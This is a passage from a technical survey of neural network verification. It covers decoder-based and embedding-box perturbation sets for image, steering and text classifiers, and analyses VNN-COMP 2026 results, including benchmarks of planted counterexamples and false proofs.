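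Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows that they are too loose. Their solver was Marabou, a complete verifier for networks made of linear pieces. Suppose the input t of one sigmoid ranges from 0 to 4, and the lower bound is the straight line joining the ends of the curve, at heights 0.5 and 0.982. Marabou might return a counterexample in which t is 2 and the pixel value is 0.741, the height of the line there. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so the decoder never produces this combination. The program then excludes the false counterexample by adding a lower bound made of two segments that meet at the true point (2, 0.881), and Marabou tries again.

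### Certified rates on learned changes

For each type of change, Wu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The classifiers were small and had not been trained for robustness. The table gives the number of images proved robust.

| Data and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
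| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The results do not separate counterexamples from undecided cases, so the fall from 76 to 4 for shear could reflect a fragile classifier, a hard verification problem or both.

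A separate test measured the largest δ that each of three methods could prove. All three received the same joined network, so differences in input format can't explain the results, as they might for RsO's lead on coupled sets. For sheared digits and the smallest pair of networks, linear bound propagation alone reached an average δ of 0.104. Branch and bound on the ReLUs raised it to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. For fog, the averages were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. Splitting the ReLUs helped more than refining the sigmoids, which also took longer (84 seconds against 8 for the digits).

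The comparisons with stronger verifiers used norm balls. On four sigmoid networks with 99 images each, PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, completed 52 to 65 proofs per network alone and 63 to 96 with refinement. On 35 competition problems, α,β-CROWN solved 29 alone and 30 with refinement. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the current α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, applies branch and bound to general nonlinear functions.

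Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4% of images after ordinary training, 73.8% after training against PGD, and 86.6% after training with a model of the expected change. Accuracy on generated images was a poor predictor of how many images the verifier could certify. A fourth method, invariant risk minimisation, had almost the same accuracy on generated images as PGD training (78.7% against 79.5%), but only 37.0% of images were certified.

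### What a latent box covers

The parameter δ has no physical unit, unlike a rotation bound in degrees, which can be compared with how far a camera tilts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same δ can mean different amounts of change for different images and decoders. The table therefore does not show that the digit classifier handles brightness changes better than rotations of similar severity.

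The coverage of a box with δ = 0.5 is uncertain because it depends on how many of the eight numbers in z the decoder uses. This type of model treats those numbers as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so each has a 38% chance of lying between −0.5 and 0.5. The box therefore covers roughly 38% of the modelled changes if the decoder uses just one number, as it might for a change with a single strength setting, but about 0.05% if it uses all eight.

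The box is also centred on a typical changed image, which may be far from the original. The training code for blurred digits drew blur strengths from 1 to 6 and never produced an unblurred digit, so a proof may cover moderate blur but leave out very slight blur.

Despite the paper's title, code produced all the changes, including the fog. This would have made it easy to measure how closely the decoder reproduces them, but Wu and colleagues report no such measurement. They rely on a theorem by Wong and Kolter. As they summarise it, if the training loss is low enough, then with high probability a changed image x̃ has a code z with

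‖z‖₂ ≤ α and ‖D(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) − x̃‖ ≤ β,

where α and β are small constants that depend on the loss. A proof covers x̃ itself only if its code lies in the verified box and the classifier also tolerates the remaining difference of up to β. The experiments include no allowance for β. A certifier could add one by inserting pixel noise of that size between the decoder and the classifier, at the price of hundreds of extra inputs.

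Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, and that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice. They propose that people inspect the counterexamples, because a strange image points to a fault in the decoder and a realistic one to a fault in the classifier. This is a good way to learn from failed proofs, but a successful proof produces no image to inspect, so a decoder that never learned to generate heavy snow could go unnoticed.

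### Steering controllers

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applied the same idea to networks that steer a simulated car. These networks output a steering value instead of a class, so a property requires the output to stay within a range. An autoencoder reduced each 80-by-64-pixel camera image to eight latent numbers. Its training images included versions with brightness changed by up to 50% or with vertical motion blur of up to six pixels.

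They built each input region from the convex hull of the codes of many images with similar steering values, rather than centring it on one image, so one proof can cover many views of the road. A typical property requires a steering value between 0.1 and 0.4 for every code in the region for that range. They checked five such properties on two controllers at several strengths of change. α,β-CROWN confirmed 24 of 25 cases for motion blur and 21 of 25 for brightness, nearly all in under a second. When they gave each pixel its own range instead, two of the brightness properties took 3 to 5 seconds per controller.

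The results are weaker evidence about driving than they appear to be. The formal definition of a region selects images for which the controller itself produces the desired steering value, although the simulator's autopilot also recorded a value for each image. If Parameshwaran and Wang followed this definition, the region for left turns would exclude any left bend on which the controller steers right, so the test would omit the mistakes it should find.

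Parameshwaran and Wang also prove that, for any decoder, checking the controller on the decoded images is equivalent to checking the joined network on the codes. They then extend the conclusion to the camera images, which requires the decoder to reproduce those images accurately. They assume that reconstruction changes the steering output only slightly and aim for about 1%, but do not report the error they achieved.

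### Boxes around reworded sentences

For text, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two classifiers meant to protect chatbot users. One recognises questions about whether the chatbot is human, using a data set of 6,800 sentences. The other recognises medical questions among 2,917 queries. An encoder, a separate language model with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into an embedding, and the classifier takes 30 numbers as input. Casadio and colleagues verified only this small classifier, not the encoder.

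They built the boxes in the same way as the safeNLP benchmark, but in the first experiments each set of boxes came from only one kind of variant (typing errors, word changes or rephrasings). Before drawing the boxes, they rotated the axes to match the main directions of variation in the data, which makes the boxes smaller.

For comparison, they used cubes, the L∞ balls of the embedding space. ERAN verified 89% of very small cubes (ε = 0.005) for the chatbot questions and 98% for the medical ones. But these cubes contained only 1.95% and 0.09% of a test set of newly generated variants, so the proofs were nearly useless. The table compares larger cubes with the boxes, using Marabou and classifiers without robustness training. The last column counts variants that fall in any of the sets, verified or not.

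| Data and set | Average volume | Verified | Test variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Chatbot, boxes from word changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical, boxes from rephrasings | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The boxes were at least as large as the cubes and still easier to verify, so their shape must help. A cube extends equally far in all 30 directions, including directions in which rewording hardly moves the embedding. However, the medical boxes contained barely more variants than the cubes.

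Training the classifier against PGD attacks inside the boxes raised the verified share to 45% for the chatbot boxes and 82% for the medical ones. Training inside cubes gave 42% and 66%. For the chatbot questions, most of the gain came from adversarial training on a set of suitable size, and the set's shape made little difference.

Casadio and colleagues also ran several verifiers on the best medical combination:

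| Verifier | Input set | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.4% |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.2% |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.4% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.7% |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.1% |

In the reachability tool CORA, replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the number of proofs. This is direct evidence that the shape of the input set matters, though from only one small classifier. Casadio and colleagues did not try zonotopes with α,β-CROWN or Marabou because these tools do not support them. The linear layer described in the theory section would have made this possible.

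They consider the convex hull of the embedded sentences the ideal set, but reject it because computing it in 30 dimensions takes too much computation. That computation goes into finding the hull's faces, which a verifier that accepts linear constraints does not need. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the known embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and a star set or a mixed-integer program can encode this directly. But a hull of 17 points in 30 dimensions has no volume, so new rewordings would almost never fall inside it. Tighter sets are easier to verify but cover fewer new sentences.

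### New rewordings and points without sentences

Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. A successful proof is still valid, since it covers more points than it needs to. But when a proof fails, the counterexample may be a list of 30 numbers that no sentence produces, and nobody can reliably turn it back into text to check. The decoder-based methods return an image, which a person can inspect.

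Missed rewordings are a more serious problem, and the box's construction makes them likely. Suppose a box encloses 17 points, representing a sentence and 16 variants. Another variant from the same source has a 2 in 18 chance of falling outside the box's range in a given coordinate. If the 30 coordinates varied independently, the variant would have a (16/18)³⁰, or about 3%, chance of falling inside the whole box. A 90% chance would require about 570 points per box.

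The 47.7% in the earlier table is much higher, partly because the coordinates are not independent and the data set contains many similar questions, each with its own box. The test was also easy because its chatbot variants contained only typing errors and changes to individual words, and the boxes were built from word changes too. It did not include questions with the whole sentence reworded.

A later experiment added rephrasings from the language model Vicuna and counted only variants inside verified boxes. The best results were 21.7% of 44,013 variants for the chatbot questions and 70.6% of 15,530 for the medical ones. But these totals equal the number of variants that Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes, so the test appears to contain no new wording. In the medical case, they had dropped variants whose embeddings pointed in too different a direction from the original's,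 which left 14,943, and Marabou verified 73.5% of the boxes. If the verified boxes contained only the variants used to build them, we would expect a share of about 70.7%, which is close to the reported 70.6%.

The published results therefore don't show how many unseen rewordings a verified box contains. One could measure this by building the boxes from some of the variants and testing them on the others, preferably with rephrasings from a different language model or from people. The classifier can still be right about a rewording outside the boxes. On reworded test sentences, the same chatbot classifier recognised 94% of the questions it should have, far more than the proofs cover.

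The choice of encoder also has a large effect. With an encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified at most 25% of the medical boxes, because the larger encoder spread the same variants over a much larger volume.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

A box is also wrong if the original label no longer fits some of the variants used to build it. For example, Vicuna turned one user's question about whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 pairs of sentences. For Vicuna's versions of the chatbot questions, one judged 20% of the labels wrong and the other 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. For the medical questions, one judged 4% wrong and was unsure about another 8%, while the other judged 0% wrong and was unsure about 26%.

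Vicuna produced about 3.6 versions of each chatbot question. If a fifth of these versions have the wrong label and the errors fall at random, about half of the boxes contain at least one mislabelled sentence. Proving that the classifier gives the assigned label throughout such a box also proves that it misclassifies that sentence.

Casadio and colleagues propose measuring this problem by the embedding error, the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the other class. They found at most three such boxes among the 3,400 for the chatbot questions and none for the medical ones, and conclude that the effect is not severe in practice. However, their test detects only variants of sentences that the data set assigns to the other class. It misses variants whose original label was right but became wrong when the sentence was reworded, which is the kind of error the two annotators found.

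They propose verifying only the class for which a miss would be dangerous. The classifier would screen messages before they reach the chatbot, so a few harmless sentences in a box for that class would cause an unnecessary disclosure or a refusal to answer, which they accept. If a box meant to contain only safe messages included dangerous ones, the classifier would let those through, and the proof would wrongly certify them as safe.

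## Evidence from the verification competition

The image and text studies each tested a few tools on their own networks, so their results are hard to compare. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs many tools on the same cases. In 2026 it included zonotope, star-set and bound-propagation tools, and several of its benchmarks used input sets that are not norm balls. But the tools received boxes in those benchmarks, so the coupling between features was represented only where the benchmark had built it into the network.

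### Rules and tools

Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Networks come in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and properties in VNN-LIB, a language in which the benchmark's author describes the counterexample to look for. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team chooses either one of the servers with a graphics processor or the one without, which has 64 processor cores.

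A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. Tools get no extra points for answering faster within the time limit. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark of 12 cases counts as much as one of 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 cases in 2026, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

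The correct answer is usually unknown in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier years they accepted points that broke the property's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a slightly larger input set may contain a counterexample that the original set does not. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the set. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

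Thirteen tools took part. NNV, n2v and nnenum use star sets, and CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the newcomer Bright combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, mixes nearly all of these techniques. SuperSimple is a plain baseline that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem, so it gives a rough measure of what an attack and a quick bound can do without search.

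### Results on sets that are not balls

Four benchmarks are especially relevant. Two are the sheared digits and the sentence boxes (SafeNLP) described earlier. The third, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements in indoor scenes. In the fourth, a generative network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the given distance. Each entry in the table gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not enter or solved nothing.

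| Tool | Main method | Sheared digits (72) | MetaRoom (100) | SafeNLP (1,080) | Road scenes (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 64 + 8 | 93 + 6 | 418 + 662 | 8 + 12 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture | 64 + 8 | 93 + 6 | 418 + 662 | 8 + 12 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 64 + 8 | 93 + 5 | 387 + 660 | 8 + 11 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 64 + 8 | 90 + 0 | 258 + 639 | 0 + 7 |
| NNV | Star sets | 49 + 8 | 92 + 4 | 254 + 645 | 0 + 11 |
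| n2v | Star sets | 64 + 8 | 91 + 5 | 161 + 644 | 0 + 6 |
| nnenum | Star sets | – | 50 + 2 | 262 + 579 | 0 + 1 |
| SuperSimple | PGD, then CROWN | 53 + 8 | – | 161 + 662 | – |

Six tools, the five in the table and NeuralSAT, settled all 72 cases of sheared digits. A decoder generates the images in this benchmark, so every tool receives the full coupling between pixels. SuperSimple proved 53 of the 64 robust cases without splitting anything, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best methods from one another.

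The road scenes are harder, although they have only five free inputs (the distance and four noise values). CORA and the three star-set tools proved none of the eight cases that the leading tools proved. Having few inputs helps when a tool can split them, but the bounds must still pass through a large image generator, which in some cases is a vision transformer. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, proved all eight cases, so zonotopes alone don't explain the failures.

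Eight of the thirteen tools, including Bright and NeuralSAT, settled at least 90% of the cases in MetaRoom, but only for tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering a single degree of rotation with pieces that narrow would take 2,000 proofs per image. The benchmark also gives the tools only the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement, so they worked on a box with 5,376 independent inputs instead of a curve with one parameter. A proof still covers the real movement, but any of the six counterexamples may be an image that the camera never produces.

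SafeNLP gives the clearest comparison of proofs because α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both settled every case, so the correct answer is known even where other tools reached none. Of the 418 robust boxes, PyRAT proved 93%, CORA and NNV about 61% each, and SuperSimple 39%. The classifier has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so a tool can compute the range of each neuron's input over a box exactly, and all the looseness comes from relaxing the unstable ReLUs. Splitting removes that looseness, which explains how α,β-CROWN proved 2.6 times as many boxes as SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of bounds without a search. CORA and the star-set tools can also split, but they had only 20 seconds per box.

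Differences in software and search strategy are at least as large as the differences between star sets and zonotopes, so these columns do not show which shape works better. NNV and n2v come from the same laboratory and both use star sets, yet n2v proved 15 more of the sheared digits and NNV proved 93 more of the sentence boxes. Using boxes as inputs also removes the advantage that star sets and zonotopes might have. In the tests by Casadio and colleagues, CORA proved nearly twice as many sentence properties when it received zonotopes instead of boxes.

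### Where gradient attacks succeed

SuperSimple found a counterexample in 662 of the SafeNLP boxes, as many as the best tools. If the 418 proofs are right, no other box contains one. The tools differed in how much they could prove, but a plain gradient attack was enough to find the counterexamples.

The result is less favourable on ACAS Xu, whose boxes cover five aircraft measurements. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 known counterexamples, while SobolBox, which spreads sample points evenly over the box and then improves the most promising ones, found 42. On SafeNLP, SuperSimple found more than SobolBox, which found 203. This fits the pattern in the rotation experiments, where broad search did better than gradients when there were only a few parameters. The support is weak because SuperSimple missed only nine cases on ACAS Xu and SobolBox had far less time per case on SafeNLP.

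### Counterexamples that PGD cannot find

Ordinary benchmarks can't show how often attacks miss counterexamples, because the missed ones aren't recorded. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains networks with planted counterexamples. It starts with a random input and its L∞ ball, and chooses a point x′ near a corner of the ball, where every feature has moved by at least 98% of ε. Training then has two conflicting aims.

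The first is to make the network misclassify x′, but only just. With m(x′) as the margin of the correct class, this part of the loss is

max(0, m(x′) + 0.01).

The loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A standard classification loss would keep increasing that lead, making the planted point easier for an attack to find.

The second aim is for the network to classify every other point in the ball correctly. During training, PGD searches the ball from up to 150 starting points, and the network learns the correct label for each point PGD returns. Learning from new points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues keep the points from the last 300 rounds in the training data. After training, they run PGD on each ball again, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, along with a standard collection of other attacks. They discard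 every planted counterexample that an attack finds, which left 206 of the original 260.

In one network with 25 inputs and balls of radius 0.5, the surviving points lay on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. A cube with that half-width fills about one part in 10^82 of the ball's volume. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but an attack can still easily step over it, and training has removed the gradient that would lead the attack there.

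The 2026 competition used a new set of 60 such cases:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Two tools with a thorough search found most of the planted points, while SuperSimple found nothing. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which could have helped their tool, but vibecheck had no such connection. α,β-CROWN solved six more cases than vibecheck but scored lower because of its one error.

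The planted cases differ so sharply from SafeNLP because their networks were deliberately trained to hide a particular mistake. The SafeNLP classifiers were not, although they did go through PGD training. The planted cases prove that an attack can fail even when a counterexample exists, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks. They also provide no evidence about unusual perturbation sets, because all the sets in the 2024 paper are L∞ balls and Ladner and colleagues do not give the shape of the 2026 ones.

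### Errors and unchecked proofs

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks that contained planted counterexamples, because the two tools shared a software library that mishandled average pooling layers whenever the pooling windows overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two tools is weaker evidence when they share code. Marabou's 2023 version also gave false proofs, for vision transformers and for a network with tanh neurons.

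The competition can penalize a false proof only if someone produces a valid counterexample. This is unlikely on the vision transformer benchmark, because its creators removed nearly all cases in which PGD had found a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for the whole benchmark that later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, seven of them on the sheared digits. Removing its transformer result would raise the other tools' scores on that benchmark but would not change the overall ranking order.

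The scoring also credits answers that are not proofs. SobolBox reports "no counterexample" when its sampling and optimisation find none, and its developer calls these answers unsound. On the road scenes, it received credit for nine such answers, one more than any tool that bounds the outputs could prove. NNV and n2v include the conformal method described earlier, which gives only a probability. The results do not separate the conformal method's answers from star-set proofs.

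The recorded errors include false proofs, but also missing or invalid counterexamples, which account for most of the 955 errors of a tool called Agate. A last-minute bug had corrupted Agate's output. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, 86 of them on SafeNLP, where penalties reduced its score to zero even though it settled 963 boxes correctly. If its errors on SafeNLP and SoundnessBench had counted as undecided cases, its overall score would have risen from 1,726 to about 1,866, enough to overtake PyRAT for third place.

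Cases with known answers avoid much of this uncertainty. One competition benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and exposed 14 errors by SuperSimple and one by CORA. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks that are robust by design. In one of them, the correct class scores a positive constant plus an average of terms

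ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c,

and every rival scores zero. Each term is at least zero whatever s is, so the network can never misclassify. A certifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately loses the fact that they share s, and may compute a negative bound. Such cases measure missed proofs, while planted counterexamples reveal false ones. The constructions led Troxell and colleagues to problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. They too use norm balls.

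### The overall ranking

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous year's results under the same points system. The table shows the tools from the earlier comparisons that have a place in the 2026 main track.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344 |
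| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,150 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,056 |
| n2v | – | 8 | 985 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 451 |

The seven tools that competed in both years kept the same order, except that PyRAT passed NeuralSAT and NNV passed CORA. Scores cannot be compared across years, because the 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks and each score depends on that year's best tool.

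α,β-CROWN has a solid lead. Its own team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but it lost points only on those and scored the full 100 on each of the other 17. Further down, the ranking depends more on how many benchmarks each tool scored on. CORA averaged 81 across the 13 benchmarks on which it scored, and NNV averaged 60 across 19. CORA's higher average does not make it the stronger tool overall, because it also entered four benchmarks on which it solved nothing, including two with large image classifiers.

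Tuning and hardware also make it hard to credit a tool's score to its method. Teams may choose settings for each benchmark, and many benchmarks return from earlier years, so a new user of α,β-CROWN might not match its competition results. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say it needs no tuning. NNV does all its star-set calculations on ordinary processors, while α,β-CROWN bounds many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Choosing servers with equal rental costs does not remove this difference. PyRAT moved from a processor-only server in 2025 to one with a graphics processor in 2026.

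### Constraints between inputs

Star sets seem best suited to sets defined by linear constraints between features, but none of the main benchmarks tests this case. The file format may be one reason. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB could not express such constraints before version 2.0, though other descriptions are less clear-cut. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the old language as a subset of linear real arithmetic, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) states that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one.

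The practical obstacle was probably the lack of an official grammar. Each developer wrote a separate parser, and the parsers accepted different variants, so an author who wanted every tool to read a file had reason to use only simple ranges. Some authors worked around the format. For example, a benchmark about an aircraft's taxiing controller needed an output limit that depends on the input, so its authors added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer.

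Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and lets a property relate the inputs of several networks. It could state the brightness example directly. Let d_j be the change to pixel j, with a shared shift of up to ε and separate noise of up to δ. The perturbation set is then exactly

|d_j| ≤ ε + δ for every pixel, and |d_j − d_k| ≤ 2δ for every pair of pixels.

The second condition keeps the largest and smallest changes within 2δ of each other. Together with the first, it guarantees that some shift b of at most ε lies within δ of every d_j.

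This description is clumsy because a 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs. Introducing b as a variable would reduce it to one condition per pixel, |d_j − b| ≤ δ, but every variable in VNN-LIB 2.0 belongs to a network, so the specification would have to declare a second, trivial network just to supply b. The linear layer from the theory section describes the same set using 785 inputs in a box, which the tools can already read. The new format is more useful for sets that no linear layer can produce from a box, such as blur kernels whose weights must sum to 1, or lighting that changes only gradually across an image.

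So far the competition has hardly used this ability. Every benchmark in the main track also came in the old format, so none depended on the new one, though a few in the smaller extended track did. Roy and colleagues describe how a property can compare two networks of the same structure, for example before and after retraining, and one ACAS Xu benchmark appears to be of this kind. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases, proving 46. PyRAT proved 40, vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. PyRAT's developers credit its ability to handle such properties to zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks, but α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved more cases on this benchmark.
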